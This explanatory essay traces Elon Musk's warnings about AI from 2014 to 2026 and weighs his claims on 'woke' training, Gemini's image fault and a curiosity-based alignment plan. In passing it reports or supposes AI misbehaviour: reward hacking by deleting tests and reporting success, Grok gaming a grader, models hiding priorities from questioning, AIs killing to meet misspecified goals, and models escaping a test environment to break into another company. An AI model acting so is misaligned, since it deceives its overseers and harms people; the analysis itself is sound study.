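# Elon Musk's warnings about "woke" AI, 2023–2025

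## What did Musk warn about before "woke" AI, and did he stop?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. Since 2014 he has warned in public that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity. In December 2022 he also warned that developers were training AI on progressive political values, and that the result could be deadly. He uses the term "woke AI" for systems trained to favour these values, above all on race and gender. He blames the "woke mind virus", his phrase for progressive identity politics, which he says spreads through institutions and into AI training. He proposes a "truth-seeking" AI whose main aim is to find out what is true and understand the universe.

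Musk's early warnings were about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend, and an AI that does not is misaligned. The owner of a misaligned chatbot can switch it off, but nobody knows whether the owner of a misaligned superintelligence could, and that was Musk's early concern. His later warnings, about "woke" AI, began as a complaint about how developers tune chatbots. ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it. Developers then tune the model, which means training it further to shape how it answers and what it refuses.

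### The demon, 2014 to 2022

In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it never works out (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*). In January 2015 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, in which researchers and others asked for more work on keeping AI beneficial and under human direction.

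OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Musk has since described it as a response to Google. In a 2023 interview quoted by Futurism, he said that he used to argue about safety with Google co-founder Larry Page at Page's house, and that Page wanted "basically a digital god" as soon as possible. This is Musk's account of private conversations. He left OpenAI's board in early 2018. The company cited a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work, and Musk later added that he had disagreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do.

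His language grew stronger in those years. In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation, whereas car accidents, plane crashes and bad food harm only some people. He asked the governors for regulation. The same year he wrote that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea". In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he says he used his only one-on-one meeting with then-President Barack Obama to argue for regulating AI.

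These earlier warnings had hardly anything to do with party politics. The demon Musk described would be as dangerous to conservatives as to progressives, whichever of them summoned it. He came closest to his later warnings about "woke" AI when he told the governors that AI could spread misinformation.

### December 2022 and the months after

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Musk liked it at first. According to the Associated Press's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it was "scary good", and complained that the press was ignoring it because it was "not a far left cause". His tone had changed by 16 December, when he called it "deadly" to train AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" in a reply to Altman reproduced in itbehere's *Elon Musk Allegedly Forming New AI Venture To Take On ‘Woke’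 ChatGPT*.

The post claims that training an AI to be woke is training it to lie, and that an AI trained to lie will kill. Musk gave no argument for either claim at the time. TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* made an early objection to the first. It said that language models do state falsehoods with great confidence, but that this fault is largely separate from companies' efforts to make them less racist and sexist, and that Musk seemed to be conflating the two.

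In February 2023, users found that ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but would write one praising Joe Biden, as Daniel (2023) reported in *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’*. David Sacks, an investor and old associate of Musk's, complained in a video that OpenAI's safety layer was "very biased", and Musk commented on it. On 17 February Musk wrote "What we need is TruthGPT", a post reproduced in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. On 28 February he posted a picture of a creature labelled "Based AI" driving away "Woke AI". ("Based" is slang, originally from hip-hop, for someone unafraid to be themselves; right-wing internet users had adopted it as praise for controversial opinions.) By then he was trying to recruit researchers for a company of his own. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, said that the aim was better reasoning and factual accuracy, and that Musk did not want a chatbot with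 fewer safety features.

The day after the picture, Musk said at a Tesla investor event that AI was "quite a dangerous technology" and that he feared he had done some things to accelerate it. He did not try to connect this older worry to his new one about "woke" AI, which he had raised with a different audience.

Later that March he signed another open letter, which called for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced AI systems. Its signatories also asked whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" (quoted in Newsio, 2023). But they were concerned about advanced AI in general, and the pause would have applied to "based" and "woke" models alike. It would also have given a latecomer time to catch up, and Musk had registered a company, X.AI Corp, in Nevada on 9 March. The registration is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it doesn't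 prove he was insincere, since in 2015 he had also responded to his fear of AI by building it, with OpenAI, in the hope of building it better.

### The Carlson interview

Fox News host Tucker Carlson interviewed Musk on 13 April 2023, and the network broadcast the interview on the evenings of the 17th and 18th. Musk repeated much of his 2014 warning. He said that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, but people come out on top because they are smarter. In a passage included in RICentral's *Musk on AI regulation*, he said nobody can say what will happen when something far smarter than the smartest person arrives "in silicon form". When Carlson asked if AI might take control and make decisions for people, with no way to turn it off, Musk answered, "Yeah, absolutely," in a clip from Daily Caller News Foundation's *Video News Clips*.

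Musk told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI's founders had meant to do good, but that he could no longer tell whether they were doing it. He worried that the company was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, which he called "simply another way of saying untruthful things". He said there was "certainly a path to AI dystopia", which was to train an AI to be deceptive. He then announced TruthGPT, "a maximum truth seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", as a third option beside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. He thought it might be the safest route, since an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out an interesting part of it. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival* has the fullest record of these remarks.

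Musk's reasoning was that OpenAI tunes ChatGPT to be politically correct, that political correctness is untruth, that training for untruth is training for deception, and that deceptive AI leads to disaster. Few safety researchers would dispute the last step. The argument depends on the second and third, which Musk asserted without giving an example of a false statement that tuning had produced. Refusing to write a poem about Trump may be unfair, but it is not a false statement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, agreed in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023) that unreliable, untruthful models are a safety problem, but he thought it a mistake to tie that problem to political correctness. Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI, said of Musk, "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me.'"

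In the same conversation, Musk asked for a government agency that would first study AI, then take opinions from the industry, then propose rules. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft and rocket launches. Musk, who had dealt with plenty of regulation at Tesla and SpaceX, said, "It's not fun to be regulated." *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’* reports that he thought rules might come too late once AI was in control. Fox News reported that on the second evening he suggested the government should be able to cut the electricity to data centres if the administrators' passwords stopped working. None of these measures concerns political values. Being able to cut the power is a precaution against loss of control, which is a reason to want it for TruthGPT too.

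### From TruthGPT to Grok

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, saying its purpose was to "understand the true nature of the universe". He hired from Google's DeepMind and Microsoft, and took on Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns about extreme risks from AI, so the choice fits Musk's older warning about AI's dangers better than his newer one about "woke" AI. The name TruthGPT was dropped, and the company released its chatbot as Grok in November 2023.

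In August 2024, when he already had his own AI company, Musk backed a California bill to regulate AI. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, to be able to shut down a runaway model and to report safety incidents. It also protected whistleblowers and made companies liable if their software ran out of control. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed it. On 26 August Musk wrote that it was "a tough call and will make some people upset", but that California should probably pass the bill, and he cited the risk to the public. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, points out that the law would probably have affected Musk, because xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill the following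 month. Musk's support is fairly good evidence that he was still worried about the dangers he had warned of earlier, since the bill could have worked against his own interests and did nothing about "woke" models.

His stated odds of catastrophe support the same conclusion. In April 2023 he told Carlson that the probability of civilisation's destruction was "non-trivial", without giving a number. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that there was a chance of around 10 or 20 percent that AI would end humanity. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan 20 percent. When an interviewer asked him in July 2026 whether it was still 10 to 20 percent, he did not deny it. These are round numbers with no calculation behind them, and he took the first from Hinton, so the difference between 10 and 20 means little. But they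 stayed in that range from March 2024 to July 2026, while he was also warning about political correctness. Each time he gave one figure for the whole danger, without dividing it between an AI that nobody can control and an AI with the wrong politics.

### The American order of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

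The order's vocabulary is close to Musk's, but Trump made a different case for it. He argued that ideology built into a model can "distort the quality and accuracy of the output" and that Americans need outputs they can rely on. He did not argue that such a model might kill anyone, and the "existential threat" in the order is a threat "to reliable AI". One of the order's examples is a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but Trump cited it as a case of distorted output, alongside a model that altered the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

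The order also instructs officials to make allowances, where appropriate, for language models in national security systems. Someone who believed that political training makes an AI lethal would be unlikely to relax the rule for the part of government that has the weapons. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about the ideological judgments in their models, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. That is sensible for buying software but would be a very weak defence against a deadly machine, and it gives Musk's claim of December 2022 no official backing.

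### What he said in 2026

In 2026 Musk was still making both warnings, though he was more resigned about the first. In *Elon Musk*, an interview from that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumed that AI was the risk that worried Musk most, and Musk replied that he was not sure it was. He then said it would be foolish to assume people could keep control of machines with a million times more intelligence than all biological life. A few minutes later he said that an AI whose makers forced it to be politically correct could "go insane and do terrible things". According to *Musk Warns of Killer AI*, he also testified that AI "could kill us all" in a court case that year over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business.

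Musk's most noticed remark came in July, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that he had concluded superintelligent AI was inevitable, that trying to stop or slow it was pointless, and that people might as well enjoy the ride. In The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he says he is still worried but that his "philosophical conclusion" has moved towards optimism, and that one can be sad about the acceleration or "join the club". He did not dispute the 10 to 20 percent figure in this interview. According to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, when Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of blowing up, he said he would, and that all anyone could do was make the bad outcome less likely.

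When Musk said "enjoy the ride," he still thought AI was as dangerous as before, but he had changed his mind about what anyone could do about it. He signed a call for a pause in March 2023, but in July 2026 he thought a pause was impossible.

His idea of oversight had also moved far from the agency he had described to Carlson. He now wanted the leading laboratories to begin "immediately" reviewing each other's models for a week or two before release. Government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had flagged, because, he said, officials lack the technical understanding to judge what is safe to release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that several of the big developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, and that xAI is not a member.

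Musk recorded the interview on a Monday, and later that week OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By September he sounded less relaxed. He said on a podcast that "the danger of AI is very significant at this point" and that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "we should believe them". Legum (2026), who quotes him in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, is suspicious of all the executives giving such warnings, and calls the remedies that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed "relatively toothless". It is reasonable to be suspicious of Musk too, because he was selling a competing product, though he had been saying much the same since before he had one.

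In October he discussed the subject again with Walter Isaacson, his biographer. According to the Chinese version in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk said that the threat to human survival remained, that he had never denied it, and that no one person could call a halt. Isaacson asked what principle he would put first if he ran alignment. Musk named truth and curiosity, and warned about what happens to a machine whose makers order it to believe two contradictory things.

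## How could training on diversity or political correctness make an AI lethal?

Musk has given three independent arguments, often in the same interview. The first is that political correctness is false, so training an AI on it teaches the AI to lie, and a lying AI is dangerous. The second is that an AI might absorb the contempt for humanity that he finds in "woke" thinking. The third is that an AI ordered to bring about diversity would use any means that worked, including killing people.

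Musk first called training AI to be woke "deadly" in December 2022, but he had no example of a falsehood that such training had produced until Google provided one in February 2024.

### What went wrong with Gemini

At the start of that month, Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Musk has described the results many times since. In May 2024, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, he said that a request for the Founding Fathers of the United States had produced "a diverse group of women", and he also mentioned a request for Waffen SS soldiers, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's 'truth-seeking' AI* (2024). He later added a female pope to his examples.

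Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Someone who asks for a white vet with a dog, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

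Raghavan did not explain how the range got into the pictures. Gemini reworded users' requests to ask for diversity before passing them to the image model, which drew what the new wording described. Changing the requests without telling users was a kind of deception, but Google's designers were responsible for it, not the AI. Some refusals were misleading too. Gemini refused to draw a white rapper in the drill style, on the grounds that the music has roots in particular communities, but it drew a female drill rapper with a pistol.

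Surely nobody at Google wanted the model to depict a multiracial SS. Testing a handful of historical requests would have exposed the fault before launch, and Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, so Google most likely released it in a hurry. That is still worrying, because one of the richest companies in the world learned from the public that its model didn't behave as it had been tuned to.

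Musk told Joe Rogan in October 2025 that he had called Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, to ask why Gemini was lying about history. According to Speak's *#2404*, a rough machine transcript of the interview, Musk said Hassabis replied that his own team had built the AI and another team at Google had added the diversity. This is Musk's version of a private call, but it fits Raghavan's description of a chatbot feature that Google built on top of a separate image model, Imagen 2, and then tuned.

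### Does political correctness teach an AI to lie?

Musk told the VivaTech audience that "political correctness is often simply not true" and concluded that companies which train AI for it are programming AI to lie. *Life on Mars, 'honest' AI, and a job-free future* (Davies, 2024) reports that he expected this to "backfire very badly". The argument works only if politically correct answers are false, the AI holds something else to be true while giving them, and the habit of lying spreads from pictures of the Founding Fathers to matters of life and death.

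Gemini's pictures supported Musk's claim that training for political correctness can make an AI produce falsehoods. In 2023, TIME objected that factual errors have little to do with efforts to make models less racist and sexist. That objection was sound when Musk was complaining about ChatGPT and a poem, but it doesn't apply to Gemini's pictures, because an effort of this kind caused the error. However, much of what people call political correctness consists of word choices, refusals and judgements about what is rude, which are neither true nor false.

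It is harder to show that the AI believed one thing and expressed another, as Musk thinks it did. In a May 2024 Milken Institute interview, covered in Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview*, he said that an AI should state what it believes to be true even when that is politically incorrect. On Rogan's programme in 2025, he said that Gemini knew its pictures of the Founding Fathers were wrong. A language model can list the real Founding Fathers, but in Gemini one program reworded the request and another drew the picture, so there may have been no single program that held a belief and expressed its opposite.

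Musk cites the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as evidence that lying leads to killing. In the film, a spaceship's computer called HAL 9000 murders members of the crew. In his fullest explanation of why, Musk told Patel that HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, without letting them know what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead. He concludes that nobody should make an AI lie.

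This explanation of HAL comes from the film's sequel, in which HAL's creator says that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie", could not do it, and became paranoid. *2001*, a critical essay on the original film, quotes this dialogue. In a podcast clip titled *Yann LeCun*, LeCun instead calls the story a case of misaligned values, in which people give a machine an objective without constraints such as a rule against killing.

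LeCun's reading of HAL fits Musk's own summary better than Musk's reading does. HAL could have kept the secret by declining to answer questions. Killing the astronauts satisfied its orders only because nobody had given any weight to keeping them alive. With that weight added, HAL might still have lied, but it would have been much less dangerous to the crew. Whoever is right about HAL, a screenplay can illustrate a mechanism but is not evidence that real machines work that way.

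Patel raised the more practical objection that politics takes up little of the computing power used in training. Much more goes into rewarding models for solving problems, with some automatic check on whether they have succeeded. A model can pass the check by cheating, for example by deleting the test its code had to pass and reporting that the work is done. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can teach a model to deceive the people who rely on it even if nobody has mentioned race or gender. Musk answered that reality is the best check, since nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that a machine could design an engine that works and still mislead people about what it had done. Musk responded that people already fool each other all the time, which is true but doesn't answer Patel's objection. If training a model to deceive makes it dangerous, political correctness is probably one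 of the smaller sources of that danger.

### Could an AI inherit a wish for human extinction?

Musk argued on Rogan's podcast on 31 October 2023 that an AI's makers might unintentionally give it the values that, in his words, "have led to the destruction of downtown San Francisco". He said it might then come to believe that humanity ought to die out. He cited Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who by Musk's account had said that the world has eight billion people and would be better with none. Musk said an AI could agree with Knight and "engineer that outcome", but, as Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) notes, he did not explain how. He called the result an "accidentally extinctionist" AI, and said that a good outcome was still the most likely.

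Musk's claim that an AI inherits its makers' values is reasonable. At VivaTech he compared making an AI smarter to raising a child, and said he was worried about the values of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. In October 2025 he explained to Rogan how a model acquires values. It first trains on text from the internet. Human tutors then ask it questions and mark the answers good or bad, and their marks change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If the tutors reward every diverse picture and penalise every other kind, every picture comes out diverse. This is a fair outline of tuning. He added that developers in San Francisco no more notice their politics than a fish notices water, and people plausibly do miss assumptions that everyone around them shares. The same could be true of Musk, who also told Rogan that he considers himself a centrist.

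Musk also told Rogan that the internet is already so full of "woke" material that an AI will repeat it unless its developers push hard in the other direction. According to Speak's transcript, he said this took "an immense amount of effort" with Grok. This is hard to reconcile with his usual complaint about tuning. If he is right, tuning is not the only source of the problem, and developers who want to remove it have to do more tuning, with values of their own choosing.

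The step in Musk's argument from San Francisco's politics to human extinction is much weaker. Knight's movement asks people to voluntarily stop having children. It has little to do with racial and gender diversity, whose supporters want to include more kinds of people. Musk treats the two as one because he regards both as hostile to humanity; "Woke is fundamentally anti-human," he had written that September. Text on the internet also includes the opinions of people who want to exterminate particular races or religions. If a model can pick up a murderous ideology from its training data, it could pick up any of many, most of which are not progressive.

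The closest thing to evidence for Musk's fear came from the Gemini affair. One user reported that Gemini would argue against having children but refused to argue for it. When someone else later made the same request, Gemini gave weak reasons in favour, so either the refusal was a fluke or Google had fixed it. A chatbot that discourages parenthood is biased, and Google should want to know about it, but that bias is very far from a goal of killing everyone.

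In February 2025 Musk gave Rogan a version in which the AI's politics matter more, because its values would decide who gets punished and for what. He imagined a "super oppressive like woke nanny AI" that was omnipotent and might execute people for misgendering someone (referring to them as a gender they do not identify with). EssentiallySports quotes the passage. An omnipotent AI with conservative or religious values would be tyrannical too, so the first objection to the idea should be the AI's omnipotence.

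### Diversity at all costs

Musk put his best argument in writing on 15 March 2024, after a friend suggested that he clarify what was dangerous about woke AI, "especially forced diversity". His answer, reproduced in Geo News' *Elon Musk makes big revelation about Google's AI Gemini* (2024), was that an AI programmed "to push for diversity at all costs, as Google Gemini was", would do whatever it could to bring diversity about, "potentially even killing people". The argument requires only that the AI takes its goal literally and is powerful enough to achieve it, so it applies even to an AI that is honest and bears nobody ill will.

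He has since given Rogan two examples. In February 2025 he imagined an AI whose developers had taught it that misgendering is the worst thing that can happen. It might decide that "we'll just annihilate all humans" so that nobody could ever misgender anyone again (quoted in *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, a digest of the interview on the fan site Musk Wiki). The other example, from the same interview, is an AI ordered to accept only diverse outcomes, which might decide that too many white men held power and execute them. PolitiQuote, an online index of politicians' statements on video, has this passage in an automatic transcript that does not mark who is speaking. *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI* (Smart, 2025) quotes Musk giving both examples again in October, this time counting himself and Rogan among the men the AI would execute.

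The logic is sound, as a small example shows. Suppose a group has eight people of type A and two of type B, and a machine's only goal is to make the two numbers equal. It measures its success by the gap between them, which starts at six and should be zero.

| What the machine does | Type A | Type B | People in the group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Adds six of type B | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
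| Removes three of type A, adds three of type B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Removes six of type A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Removes everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row except the first gets a perfect score. The machine closes the gap whenever the number of As it removes plus the number of Bs it adds equals six, and the goal does not favour adding over removing. If removing people is easier than finding new ones, the machine will remove them. Whoever asked for an even split did not want the original ten harmed, but took that for granted and never wrote it down. Safety researchers call a goal misspecified when it leaves out something its author cares about, so that achieving it can do harm.

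The example also gives "at all costs" an exact meaning. Suppose the machine loses *w* points for each unit of the gap and *v* points for each person it removes, and no more Bs can be found. Removing one A then gains it *w* points and loses it *v*. If *v* is larger, the machine leaves the group at eight and two. If *w* is larger, it removes six people. An AI pursues diversity at all costs if its *w* is larger than any value its makers have put on a life.

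None of this depends on what A and B stand for. The last row of the table is a version of Musk's misgendering example, because nobody can misgender anyone if there are no people. Nobody can burn a flag, cross a border illegally or crash a car either, and a sufficiently powerful machine ordered only to prevent one of these could arrive at the same solution. LeCun finds the same fault in HAL. A goal of diversity could therefore kill people, as Musk says, but he is wrong to blame diversity.

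The machine also has to be powerful. If the one in the example only draws up guest lists, it can do no worse than exclude six people. Musk's argument therefore depends on his older warning about superintelligence. He told Rogan in October 2025 that nobody will ultimately control a superintelligence, but that the values its makers give it matter. Readers who reject the older warning will not be persuaded by the newer one. According to the Chinook Observer, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's *AI Bill of Rights*, said in September 2023 that there is "no science" in claims of extinction risk and that people should deal with the harms AI is already doing. Algorithmic discrimination is one of those harms, and Google was clumsily trying to avoid something like it when it tuned Gemini.

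### What can an image generator show?

Musk assumes in his post that Gemini already had the goal he describes. By Raghavan's account, Gemini did not pursue diversity at all costs, because Google wanted it to show a range of people only where the request left room for one. But Google failed to build that limit in, and its tuning left out historical accuracy, which Google also cared about. The resulting inaccurate images were a harmless example of what a misspecified goal can produce, and to that extent the affair supports Musk.

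Gemini's pictures are evidence that a careful company can get a diversity instruction wrong, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would kill because of one. The image generator took a request and returned a picture. It tended to put certain people in its pictures, but that is different from wanting the world to contain more of them, and it could not have acted on such a wish. An agent with a goal compares ways of reaching it, takes steps in the world and tries something else when a step fails. Developers could give an agent a badly written diversity goal, and then the table would apply, but the pictures don't show whether the agent would pursue that goal to the point of violence.

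Musk also cited Gemini's answer to a user who asked whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Thalen reports in *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI’s ‘woke’ refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner* that Gemini answered "No", which Musk called "extremely alarming". Thalen found that Musk's own Grok gave a similar answer. In an exchange that Geo News describes, Gemini called misgendering discriminatory but also acknowledged how serious a nuclear apocalypse would be. Musk wrote that as AI gained power, this "may become deadly".

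The answer is bad, but it points to a different fault from the one Musk fears. An AI that refuses to misgender anybody, whatever the consequences, is following a rule about its own conduct. It would let a nuclear war happen if it could stop the war only by breaking that rule, but it has no reason to kill anyone, because other people's misgendering does not break the rule. An AI that wipes out humanity to end misgendering is pursuing a goal for the whole world by any means. When Musk retold the story to Rogan in October 2025, the question had become whether misgendering or nuclear war was worse. That wording makes the answer sound like a ranking of outcomes, which his argument depends on.

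He also told Rogan that these priorities are still inside the models, which have learned not to express them. Safety researchers would take that seriously if it were true, because a model with hidden priorities could pass any test that consists of asking it questions. The only evidence Musk offered was that the models no longer give the old answers, which would also be the case if the developers had fixed the fault.

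## Would a truth-seeking AI be safer?

Musk proposed leaving morality out of the AI's training and giving it one goal, to understand the universe. He explained the idea in two public conversations on Twitter in the week he launched xAI. In the first, on 12 July 2023, he told two members of Congress that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so he meant to "grow an AI in a good way". NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he wanted it "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity".

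Two days later, in a talk that Readwise transcribed, Musk said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity. He said that even he, a great fan of Mars, finds it much duller than an Earth with people on it. By truth-seeking he meant reducing the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is true. On matters of opinion, the AI would answer by stating what follows from a given belief.

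Musk preferred building a truth-seeking AI to programming morality into one, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program. That is a fair concern, but xAI also has to decide whose values its AI should follow. When someone asked whether the public would have a say in the company if it built human-level AI, Musk suggested that anyone who wanted a vote on its future should have one, perhaps for a ten-dollar fee to prove they were human. There would be little need for such a vote if seeking the truth could settle the AI's values.

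### What would a curious AI do with people?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied on 17 July 2023 in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thought that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous, and that nobody knew how to build one anyway.

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Or the AI might decide that keeping society intact is a wasteful way to study people, dissect a few thousand of them and use simulations from then on. Alexander himself predicts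 that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, learn what it could from the scans, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

He is partly joking, but the logic holds. Musk compares a world of people with a world of rocks, but a curious AI would have many other options. It would leave people alone only if doing so taught it more than any other use of the same resources. Musk himself has shown that curiosity about an outcome is different from wanting it to go well. In July 2025 he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it was not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

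Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that a superintelligence that valued truth most would still kill people, because keeping humans happy and free is a wasteful way to produce truths. The land and energy that keep people alive could be used for laboratories and computers instead.

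When Patel put a similar objection to Musk in February 2026, Musk answered that an AI that wiped out humanity would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots, all much alike, and would lose the chance to see how people develop. This is his best answer. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build all over the solar system would give up very little by sparing it, but an AI still confined to the Earth would give up a lot. The answer also gives an AI a reason to keep some people but not everyone, since a small population and good records might preserve most of what was interesting about eight billion.

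Patel also pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe and are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have set aside protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. In October 2026, according to Huxiu, he said that a superintelligence would watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve. But chimpanzees are endangered, people have cleared much of their forest, and for decades researchers infected captive ones with hepatitis and HIV. Those researchers were curious, and the reserves exist largely because other people cared about the animals. Musk's plan leaves out that care, which is a separate value from curiosity.

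### Can anyone train an AI to be curious?

Alexander's other objection is that training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity its makers can devise. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and so prefer an empty solar system, about which it could be completely certain. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters. Or it might be drawn to complexity, and replace people with random noise.

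Programmers have built a crude form of curiosity into learning programs by rewarding them for reaching situations they predict badly. This helps a program explore a maze, but if the maze contains a screen of static, the program may stay in front of it because static never becomes predictable.

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, objected to the word "curious." "Models can't be curious because they're not sentient," she said, according to the Chinook Observer. She is right that the word invites people to picture a friendly scientist. However, the program in the maze seeks out static whether or not it feels anything, so her objection rules out neither Musk's plan nor Alexander's fears about it.

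Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Alexander that nobody can engineer an exact desire into an AI. They compare AI training to human evolution, which gave our ancestors appetites that led them to healthy meals on the savannah but lead people to Oreos now that Oreos exist. Similarly, an AI that seeks the truth in training may want something else once it has more options. They cite Grok's failure of July 2025, described in the next section, as an early sign that Musk's plan does not work. They also think that the way a company trains a chatbot to talk has little bearing on what a superintelligence would pursue. If they are right, Musk is wrong about the danger as well as the remedy, because a "woke" chatbot would be no more likely than a blunt one to develop into an AI that kills people.

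Musk has since found an example of the training problem in his own company. In October 2026 he told Tesla owners in Texas that in some of Grok's training records, Grok had given the right answer, the grading program had marked it wrong, and Grok had kept trying until an answer passed. He said the records read like someone answering with a gun to their head, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026). Musk concluded that developers should treat AI well, as Anthropic also believes, in case a mistreated superintelligence takes revenge.

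Suppose the answer key for 1,000 training questions has 20 mistakes. A model that always gives the true answer scores 980, while a model that always matches the key scores 1,000. The two give the same answers to the other 980 questions, and training favours the one that is not seeking the truth.

Musk proposes to address this kind of problem by looking inside the model. He told Patel that he wanted "debuggers" that could trace a mistake or attempted deception to the stage of training that caused it, down to single neurons if necessary, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. If such tools worked, developers could check an AI's motives instead of guessing at them from its behaviour, which would answer Alexander's objection. But the tools would help just as much with an AI trained for kindness or obedience.

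Alexander would choose obedience because it lets people correct mistakes. The owner of an obedient AI can order it to be curious, and if it starts vivisecting people, the owner can tell it to stop. Someone who makes an AI curious from the start loses that control. Obedient AI is also useful for office work, so developers get years of practice with it before superintelligence arrives. They could also ask a slightly superhuman obedient AI to help solve alignment, while a curious one might prefer to study insects.

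But developers have to train for obedience too, and that training could go wrong in the same way. Alexander admits that the field is still trying to get AIs to follow orders at all. An obedient superintelligence would also give its owner enormous power. He can only hope that many people with many AIs would keep one another in check, as governments do now. Still, it is easier to correct a bad order than a bad goal.

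### The Waluigi effect

Musk's other reason for not programming morality into AI was that a model trained to be good might turn into its opposite. This supposed tendency is called the Waluigi effect, after the nasty counterpart of Luigi, a good-natured character in Nintendo's video games. "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time," Musk said, as quoted by Hawley in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*.

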